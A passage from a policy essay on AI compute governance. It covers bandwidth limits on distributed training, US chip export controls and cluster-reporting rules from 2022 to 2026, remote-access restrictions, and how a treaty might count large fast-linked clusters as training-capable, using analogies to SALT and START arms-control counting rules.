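| 1 gigabit a second (125 MB) | $13 million |
| 100 megabits a second (12.5 MB) | $31 million |
| 30 megabits a second (3.75 MB) | $119 million |
| 10 megabits a second (1.25 MB) | $2.8 billion |

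Home and office internet speeds are only a modest obstacle to training, but the penalty rises steeply as speeds fall to near 1 MB a second, where Sarbakysh and Moskvin set their limit. So an ordinary internet connection is poor evidence that chips cannot take part in training, but a deliberately restricted one may be good evidence. The figures would be lower for larger groups of chips. A GB200 rack has about ten times the capacity of one of Rahman's sites and could do much more work between exchanges.

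*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a broader criticism of compute governance, a warning that the value of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also suggests that large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade. Rahman agrees that existing technical countermeasures are insufficient, but argues that tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers could make distributed training detectable. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the institute has since added a memory limit to its draft treaty.

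The hundredfold saving weakens the sign, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimates for ordinary training and inference differ by a factor of about 100,000, so a roughly thousandfold gap would remain. Scher and Thiergart's calculation for Llama 3.1 shows that combining several methods could close much of that gap, but nobody has publicly tested how well those combinations work for the largest models.

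### Training that consists mostly of inference

The estimates above concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and the chips that do it do not need to exchange gradients.

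Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, used this method for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines contributed and that inference used four times as much computation as the training itself. About 80 percent of the computation would therefore have looked like the ordinary work of running a model for customers.

The machines that generate the attempts need new copies of the parameters as the model improves. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter, so sending each update at 1 MB a second would take almost 18 hours. A strict cap would therefore slow reinforcement learning, unless the rule allowed frequent loading of new models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left open whether their limit would prevent it.

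A developer can also fine-tune a model by changing only a few parameters. LoRA, a popular technique, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small added set. If that set were 0.1 percent the size of a 671-billion-parameter model, its gradients would be about 1.3 GB per step instead of 1.34 TB. Sending them at ten seconds a step would still require about 134 MB a second each way. But many fine-tuning jobs are small enough to run inside one group of chips, where the limit does not apply.

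Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so it weakens a ban on large pretraining runs only a little. It would do much more to weaken an agreement meant to stop all improvements.

### Able to train, or training

Many chips with fast links show that a cluster could train a large model, not that it is doing so. Serving large models also requires fast links, at least within each group of chips. Llama 3.1's parameters take up about 810 GB, and a machine with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory, so even one copy needs more than one machine. An operator may also want to use the same chips to serve customers one month and train a model the next.

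Network traffic is evidence of how chips are being used. If a hundred groups of chips exchange terabytes every few seconds, training is a likely explanation, though workloads that Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test, such as scientific simulations, might produce the same pattern. Their monitor could raise an alarm about suspicious activity, while a physical cap on network speed would limit what the cluster could do. Neither would work once the operator removed it. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a government leaving an agreement could quickly restore fast links, much as a missile's owner could put back the warheads that New START no longer counted.

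They propose to locate the chips, exclude the sites that could not support a large training run, and then check what the others are doing, partly by accounting for chip-hours. At the speed they estimate for an H100, training Llama 3.1 takes about 26 million chip-hours. A cluster of 16,384 H100s provides about 144 million a year, so its operator could account for 80 percent of them and still have enough left to train the model.

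## US rules that define chips and clusters by speed and size, 2022 to 2026

American regulators have used the speed of chips and the size of computing facilities as signs of AI capability since 2022. Most of their rules are export controls written and enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The US government can impose these rules on sellers without another government's consent and can rewrite them within a year. But the officials who approve chip shipments have much the same problem as the SALT negotiators, because they cannot see what buyers will do with the chips.

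### The link-speed test of 2022

The first of these rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), used specifications to define which chips it controlled. The bureau wanted to keep China from using advanced chips to design weapons, modernise its armed forces and run surveillance systems. When discussing American help for Chinese chip factories, it noted that China's policy of combining civilian and military research made restricted uses harder to identify.

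A chip needed a licence for export to China if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 GB a second with other chips. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The exchange rate counted both directions and excluded transfers to and from the chip's own memory. The bureau reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

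These thresholds fitted Nvidia's A100 almost exactly. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its links carry 600 GB a second. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800, which computes as fast as the A100 but has links of 400 GB a second. It then sold them the H800, a version of the newer H100 with links cut from 900 GB a second to 400.

The bureau could not verify what a Chinese buyer would do with the chips, so it used their specifications as a proxy. It presumed that any chip above both thresholds would be used against American interests, and it applied this presumption to every chip of a model, much as SALT II did with missiles. Because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds, Nvidia avoided it by reducing link speed while keeping the processing power.

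That did its customers little harm, because 600 GB a second is far above the speed at which training becomes impractical. The A800's links are 400,000 times faster than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 MB a second, although that limit is for links between groups of chips, while the export rule applied to each chip. Exchanging data between two A800s in the same machine took at most one and a half times as long as between two A100s, and Nvidia did not have to slow the network between machines.

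### Processing power and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test. It kept essentially the same processing score, renamed total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. A chip fell under the main control if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A second tier covered somewhat weaker chips.

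Without the link test, slowing a chip's connections no longer removed it from the control. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density test targeted buyers who might replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a designer cuts a chip with a TPP of 4,900 and an area of 800 square millimetres into three equal parts. Each part has a TPP of 1,633, but its density is still 6.1, so it remains controlled. If the designer cut the chip into four, each part would have a TPP of 1,225 and fall outside the control, but the buyer would have to link four times as many chips.

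| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB a second) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

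Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The rule's second tier began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 fell just below both thresholds. It had the same link speed as the H100 and faster memory than the H100, and memory often limits inference more than processing power does. The rule therefore allowed a chip that was poor for pretraining but very good for running models, including the inference that makes up most of reinforcement learning.

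In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. This brought back link speed as a test, 18 months after the bureau had dropped it. The government later loosened its policy, and a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensing certain advanced chips for China. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips have the capabilities stated in the application. One advantage of using a specification as a proxy is that anyone with a sample chip can test it.

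The first loophole stayed open for about 13 months. When companies complained that the 2022 rule gave them too little time to prepare, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. The bureau was probably right, but the loophole gave the same buyers more than twice as long to stock up on A800 and H800 chips.

### What DeepSeek's H800s show

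In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 is the base of DeepSeek-R1 and has the same 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The main run covered 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The run took 2.66 million chip-hours.

Each H800 therefore achieved about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, not far below the 4 × 10¹⁴ that Scher and Thiergart assume for an H100. The comparison slightly favors the H800, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. To reduce communication overhead, DeepSeek's engineers also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data and arranged the model so that each token went to at most four machines.

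The run is strong evidence that a 400 GB/s link did not prevent serious training, and therefore that the 2022 threshold was in the wrong place. It is not evidence that training can do without fast links, because DeepSeek's machines were in one cluster on a fast network, with links far faster than the speeds at which Rahman's costs begin to rise.

It is also weak evidence about whether export controls work in general. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until late 2023, so DeepSeek did not need to evade the controls to get this type of chip. V3 used about a twelfth as much computation as Llama 3.1, and nobody knows what the same engineers would have built with more or faster chips.

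### Supercomputers and floor space

The 2022 rule also restricted exports for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The volume equals that of 400 racks, each four feet square and six and a half feet high.

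The volume limit separates one large machine from many computers with the same combined capacity. Racks close together can have short, fast connections, so the volume substitutes for measuring the network. The Bureau of Industry and Security could not see what a machine would calculate. It was worried about nuclear explosions, hypersonic missiles and other weapons, and it noted that the United States had restricted four Chinese organisations in 2015 over supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work. Under the new rule, an exporter that knew its goods were going to a large enough machine in China needed a licence, whatever the machine was for.

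An H100 performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so roughly 3,000 of them meet the definition of a supercomputer. At 32 chips to a rack, they would fill about 94 racks, which would take up less than a quarter of the permitted volume. An operator trying to escape the definition by spreading out its racks would have to space them very widely.

The definition fits scientific computing better than AI, which mostly uses 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek trained one of the best models of its day on 2,048 H800s, whose combined 32-bit capacity of about 137 petaflops is only two-thirds of the threshold.

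### A presumption for chip factories

A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs may not know what a chip is for or who will end up with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this by creating a legal presumption that a logic chip made with sufficiently advanced technology exceeds the main performance thresholds and is meant for data centres.

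The factory can overcome this presumption by showing that the designer is on a list of approved companies or is otherwise authorised. Alternatively, the factory or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The A100 has 54 billion and the H100 has 80 billion. A transistor count is a crude measure of what a chip can do, but a factory can estimate it from the design without understanding the software that will run on it.

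Under SALT's presumptions, the owner had no such opportunity, because a missile's load could change after any inspection. A finished chip does not gain transistors, so it makes more sense to let a factory rebut the presumption. The drawback is that companies that want to join the approved lists have to file an application with a government committee, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explains.

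### The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, dealt with clusters inside the United States, whereas the export rules described so far deal mainly with goods sent abroad. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any "potential large-scale computing cluster" they acquired, built or owned, along with its location and total computing power.

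Section 4.2(b) defined a cluster until the department wrote its own definition. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by networking of over 100 gigabits a second, and together had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. The machines only had to be "transitively" connected, so a chain of fast links between two machines was enough, even without a direct cable.

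An H100 has a theoretical maximum of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so about 100,000 H100s would reach the order's threshold of 10²⁰. But the order did not specify the number of bits. With 8-bit arithmetic, 50,000 would be enough. Counting sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, doubles the advertised speed again and lowers the number to 25,000. A company with 40,000 H100s could therefore have argued that its cluster was above the threshold or below it.

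The order gave no reason for using theoretical capacity, but the advantages are fairly clear. An owner can calculate it from a list of the chips it has bought, before the cluster is switched on. Actual use changes from hour to hour, and checking it would require records that might reveal customers' business. An idle cluster would have counted in full, as an empty silo did in 1972.

The unverifiable fact was whether a cluster would be used to train a very powerful model. The rule presumed this of every cluster that counted, but only required that the cluster be reported, so wrongly counting one would have burdened its owner with little more than a form. The burden would have been much greater under a rule that limited or banned such clusters.

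The threshold was also very high. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 had a capacity of about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a sixth of the threshold. The order also made developers report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Scher and Thiergart's estimate of useful speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 29 days to train such a model, and Meta's would take about six months. A company could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster it did not have to report. It would still have had to report the model, but that rule worked only if the company was honest about how much computation it had used.

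In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The proposal raised the link-speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and specified measuring capacity without sparsity, which ruled out the lowest of the three readings above. The department expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models or clusters.

The higher link-speed threshold would have made it less likely that an ordinary cloud data centre counted by accident. Large H100 clusters commonly give each chip a connection of 400 gigabits a second, so they would have counted under either version. But the change would also have let an evader use faster links without reporting. A cluster with connections of 290 gigabits a second would not have been reportable, though each connection carries about 36 GB a second, or 36,000 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit. Companies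 whose clusters counted only had to file a report, so few would have slowed their own training to avoid it.

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the instruction to collect regular reports on large American clusters, and the proposed rule never became final. The export controls, which rest on a separate law, continued. Because the reporting system lasted so briefly, there is almost no evidence of how companies would have adapted to it.

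Biden's officials had also published a much broader export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before the revocation. It would have capped most countries' total imports at 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s), would not have counted toward the cap. The United States never enforced the rule.

### Renting chips from abroad

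For years, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could rent one in another country. A client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that export controls did not cover providing cloud computing. The bureau confirmed this view in 2014.

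The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, largely ended this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau decides applications case by case.

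Computing power counts as significant above 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this threshold applies to the power supplied by a single data centre or by several "linked" ones. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. By Rahman's figures, fewer than five racks of GB200 chips would also reach it.

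| What 760 H100s could train | Chip-hours | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, main run | 2.66 million | About 5 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26 million | About 4 years |

The threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in Biden's order, low enough to cover a cluster that could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in a reasonable time. The bureau deliberately did not separate training from inference, writing that the rule covers computing power at a level "that can be used for training or running" advanced models. Because the Chinese customer's use of the chips is hidden, the bureau goes by how much capacity the customer rents and presumes that anything above the threshold is dangerous enough to need a licence.

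The rule's only exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. These run on the same chips as other programs, so a data centre can apply the exception only if it knows what its customer is running or believes what the customer says. The exception can therefore depend on trust, as Brezhnev's assurance about the Backfire bomber did. A company with a large recommender business could rent thousands of chips for recommendations and train a language model on some of them.

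### Who has to know what

The bureau requires chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. The exporter's knowledge at the time of the sale is what matters. Under American export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and an exporter cannot avoid having such knowledge by deliberately not asking.

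A licence is also needed if a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts to supply a Chinese company above the threshold. Whoever makes that change must get the licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements open to challenge.

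The definition of linked data centres covers facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, with no minimum speed for the connection between them. It is broader than the 2023 order's definition, which counted only machines in one building complex. This is sensible because training now works well across distant sites, but it replaces a numerical threshold with a description that lawyers can argue about.

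Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators. Each operator supplies about 11 million TPP, which is below the threshold. The company then has 2,800 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3, and could connect them over the internet with its own software. It is unclear whether the four sites would then count as "linked", and the operators may not know about one another. Training would be less efficient than in one cluster, but probably only modestly, because each group of 700 chips is far larger than the sites in Rahman's simulation.

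### Early reactions

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) collects reports of a sharp industry response. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects.

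Much of this may have little to do with the threshold of 12 million TPP. The same rule separately required a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. That requirement alone would explain the halted shipments. The attempts to sell chips and the suspended loans are better evidence that operators are taking the limit on Chinese customers seriously.

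Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which would make it easier to show how much each group receives. The strakelets on the Air Force's B-52s served a similar purpose, but they were visible to satellites. Only the operator and anyone it admits can see which customer is using a rack.

On November 17, two days before the rule took effect, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Some American analysts think the rule leaves too much open. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, where limits on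 foreign data centres would not apply to them.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that the American lead in computing capacity in 2027 would be 12 to 1, rather than 6 to 1, if the United States enforced its limits on remote access, stopped smuggling and withdrew the licences that let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The estimate combines all three measures, so it does not show how much the remote-access threshold would contribute. Rhodium thinks a muddled compromise is more likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

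## Could a treaty presume that large, fast-linked clusters can train?

A treaty on AI training would have to bind governments, whereas American export rules bind the companies that sell or rent out chips. Each government would have to accept a count of the other's computing capacity without seeing what the chips were doing. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Rahman's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

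The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit computation instead, which they call "an available proxy". To enforce that limit, the coalition would have to know which sets of chips could carry out such a run.

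### The 16-chip threshold

Article II of the draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second) or more memory (1,280 GB). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked "to perform workloads together".

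The draft's examples of what its definition covers include a GB200 rack, every supercomputer, and three servers in one building with eight H100s each. Two such servers hold exactly 16 chips and fall outside the definition, but adding a third brings all 24 chips under it, even if no cable connects the third server to the others.

An inspector can check where chips are and how fast the links between them are. Whether distant chips are working together is much closer to the hidden fact that a counting rule is supposed to avoid having to verify. MIRI acknowledges that an evader could collect thousands of chips in small groups and, if someone found one group, deny that it was part of anything larger.

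The memory limit was added later to make this harder. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but 141 GB of memory, so the limit reduces the number of H200s allowed outside monitoring from 16 to nine. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. MIRI's description of the loophole as closed is too strong, since doubling the cost would not stop a determined government. The number of sites is a bigger obstacle, because technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of them without anyone revealing them.

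Owning a covered cluster would be legal. Each country would have 120 days to move its covered clusters into declared facilities, and would then update a register of them every 90 days. Monitors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training large new ones. The 16-chip threshold would therefore determine where monitors are sent, whereas SALT II's type rule made it unnecessary to send any.

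The draft relies on presumptions in two places. Under Article VII, the owner must switch off the chips if the available methods cannot give enough assurance about what the chips are doing. Under Article II, unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a violator could not excuse itself by claiming a harmless aim.

### Is 16 too low?

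Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly to avoid affecting ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The researchers calculated that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent of their theoretical speed, would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore finish a modest training run quickly, but a prohibited run would be impractical. They call their speed assumptions optimistic, and DeepSeek's H800s did achieve only about a third of the assumed speed. At that rate, 16 chips would need nearly six years to reach 10²⁴.

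One could object that the threshold could safely be much higher. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With 16-bit arithmetic at 50 percent of theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to match them. Even if better algorithms cut the requirement tenfold, 64 chips would need about 50 years.

But the draft's prohibition begins at 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth of the computation used in those runs. On the draft's own assumptions, 64 H100s would reach that threshold in six months. The tenfold allowance for better algorithms would also run out in about two years if, as in an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year.

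The argument is therefore mostly about the 10²⁴ threshold. It is slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Someone who is confident that models of DeepSeek-V3's size are harmless will find the 16-chip threshold needlessly strict.

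A more practical difficulty is finding the clusters. The times below assume that each H100 works at 40 percent of its theoretical 16-bit speed.

| H100s working together | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Finding the cluster, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years | Quite difficult below this size |
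| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |

If a treaty prohibited training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, verifiers could concentrate on clusters that intelligence agencies can probably find on their own. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would also have to find clusters of a few hundred chips, and would need help from sales records, domestic police and whistleblowers.

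### Small groups with slow links

The draft counts chips in the same building as one cluster, however slow the links between them. Under a "fixed set" policy, whether chips counted as one cluster would depend on the speed of those links. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described the idea in a 2024 paper on exempting some chips from export controls. Chips could exchange data quickly within a small, fixed group but only slowly with chips outside it. An operator could own many groups and use them all to serve customers, but could not easily combine them for a large training run.

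Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that a verifiable fixed set would make other governments more confident about how fast a country could train large models. They are cautious about whether it is practical, because Scher and Thiergart thought it would need very slow links.

The size of the group also matters. At 40 percent of theoretical speed, a single GB200 rack could reach 10²⁴ operations in about six months but would need 48 years to reach 10²⁶. Slowing the links between racks would do little to enforce the draft's limit of 10²⁴ but would seriously obstruct the largest runs. Slowing the links between groups small enough to enforce that limit would inconvenience ordinary users. At one byte per parameter, a model with more than about 1.3 trillion parameters would not fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so its operator would need fast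 links between groups just to run it.

### What nuclear inspections suggest

Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI training would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had managed. Engineers would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the operator's secrets, and governments would need to start with a limited system that they could strengthen later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

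Baker also found that, at first, inspectors checking whether countries without nuclear weapons were building them concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite the inspections. A rule for counting clusters has the same weakness, because it applies only to clusters that somebody has found.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat undeclared computing as a separate problem from checking what declared chips are doing. They also warn that a government could verify compliance with a technical rule perfectly and still miss the rule's purpose. For example, proving that a model used fewer than a certain number of operations does not prove that the model is safe.

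Harack and colleagues make the more pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training across distant sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. They still conclude that governments could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort. Their plan cannot rely on a size threshold, because they also assume that small data centres will matter as much as large ones.

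Five years may be too long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is changing much faster.

### A specimen rule

All these proposals would eventually have someone check what the chips are doing. A counting rule in the style of SALT II would avoid that by counting every sufficiently capable cluster. It might read:

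1. A set of AI chips is one cluster if its combined capacity exceeds 10,000 H100-equivalents and its groups can exchange data faster than 1 MB a second.
2. Every such cluster counts as training-capable, whatever its owner says it is doing and whether or not it is switched on.
3. Each cluster counts for the operations it could perform in a year at 40 percent of its theoretical speed.
4. If a smaller or slower cluster trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, every cluster of the same design counts from then on.
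5. A cluster stops counting when its owner destroys enough chips or fast connections, under inspection, to bring it below the limits.

The numbers are illustrative. Ten thousand is roughly the size of the smallest cluster that Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find without much trouble, and 1 MB a second is the limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. Some parts of the rule are based on existing proposals, and others are extrapolations from the nuclear treaties.

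| In the nuclear treaties | For computing clusters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flight test | A training run above an agreed size | Inference from SALT II |
| Type | A factory-built rack, or a registered cluster design | Racks: Scher and colleagues' examples. Designs: inference |
| Functionally related observable difference | Slow links between groups of chips | Inference from the fixed set |
| Attributed warheads | Operations a year at a fixed share of theoretical speed | Inference from START I |
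| Irreversible downloading | Certified destruction of chips | Scher and colleagues |
| Destroying the old warhead platform | Destroying the fast connections | Inference from START I |

A treaty can easily define a type for a rack that leaves the factory complete. Every GB200 rack exceeds the draft's threshold, so nobody has to measure each one. Larger clusters are much less uniform, because operators assemble them on site and can change the network later. Two data centres with identical racks may connect those racks very differently. A treaty would need something like SALT II's five percent rule to decide when a changed network became a new design.

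Flight tests have no good equivalent in AI training. Foreign radars can follow a missile in flight, but a training run takes place indoors. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs so many chips and so much power and coordination. Those needs may reveal a large computation, but not whether it is training, since serving millions of customers also takes a great deal of power. A finished model shows that training took place, but not which cluster the developer used.

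Inspectors could ask an owner to run a standard training job and measure its speed, but an owner who wanted a low count would have an incentive to run the job badly. Missile tests were more trustworthy because the military needed them, whereas a cluster owner can rehearse in private. Clause 4 would therefore mainly catch runs that a company announced or a whistleblower reported.

### Marking a cluster, and taking it off the count

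Slow links would make the cluster worse at training, so they would be a functional difference, like removing a bomber's bomb bay. The B-52's strakelets only identified the aircraft. But satellites could not see slow links. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a related argument that Hickey made in 2024, based on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Hickey recommended making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, so that a later treaty would have something to verify.

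Chips that could run models but not train them would be a more lasting difference. MIRI's *Summary* notes that some companies already sell chips specialised for inference. These would probably be inefficient at pretraining, but a determined government might still use them for it. A treaty would need chips deliberately designed to make training impossible.

Under the draft, broken and surplus chips count as working until the coalition certifies their destruction, and their owners may not salvage parts without permission. START I treated empty silos similarly.

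The draft has no comparable rule for links, and replacing a slow cable with a fast one is far easier than rebuilding a silo. A country with 100,000 H100s on slow links could recable them and then perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Other governments would have the recabling time plus a month to notice and respond, and they might not notice at all if inspectors had already left.

Destroying the fast network connectors on each machine would slow this down, much as destroying the old warhead platform did under START I. Permanently disabling the connectors inside the chip would be even better. Harack and colleagues sketch a similar mechanism for small devices, in which a switch blows fuses inside the hardware so nobody can install another model. They call the approach speculative, and nobody has shown that it would work for network links.

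Scher and colleagues accept that a country could break out of the agreement quickly. They would gather chips in fewer places, where other countries could disable them more easily, and perhaps limit how many chips factories make each year. Getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but they decided against this because it would also end the harmless uses of AI.

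### Most of the count would be commercial

A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of theoretical speed performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year, and clause 3 would count all of them as training. If the cluster's owner used 90 percent of that capacity to serve customers, the rule would overcount its training tenfold. Moscow could tolerate SALT II's overcount of about 7 percent, but few governments would accept a rule that miscounted most of their commercial computing as training.

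A high ceiling would make the overcount harmless. A limit of 10²⁸ attributed operations a year would give each country room for 79 such clusters, but it would also allow 100 training runs of 10²⁶ operations every year, so it would hardly limit training. A low ceiling would restrict training but would also shut down commercial services.

Fixed sets would let an operator leave its inference chips off the count by accepting slow links, and use its allowance for clusters that actually train models. This would work best for operators that can easily separate training from inference, and less well for companies that want to move the same chips between them from week to week. Reinforcement learning would also be awkward to classify, since it can consist mostly of inference.

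A treaty could also attach a lighter consequence to being counted. The draft requires monitoring of covered clusters but does not cap their number, so a commercial operator whose cluster is counted can stay in business. However, someone has to do the monitoring.

Daley explains why this is much harder than counting silos, using two variables that Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed for weapons technology. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish prohibited from permitted uses. The other is how thoroughly the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need more access when uses are hard to distinguish, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is highly integrated.

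Missile silos are distinctive and have few other uses. Biotechnology does badly on both variables, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and a visit to the plant may reveal commercial processes. Daley, who applied the variables to AI in August 2026, places computing between silos and biotechnology. A large data centre is easy to recognise, but one cluster may serve researchers, customers, intelligence analysts and the military. An inspector who looked closely enough to identify a training run might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its chips for war.

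If a treaty counted all large, fast-linked clusters as training, inspectors would need less access because they would not have to distinguish between uses. Still, the more the economy depended on these clusters, the greater the economic cost of counting them all would be. Military data centres are the best candidates for such a rule. A government could keep inspectors out and, in return, accept that all the capacity inside counted as training. This could work under a ceiling, where that capacity would count against the government's allowance, but not under the draft's outright prohibition. The draft instead suggests more automated checks and less physical access for sensitive sites, and concedes that treating sites differently might seem unfair.

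### Keeping the threshold up to date

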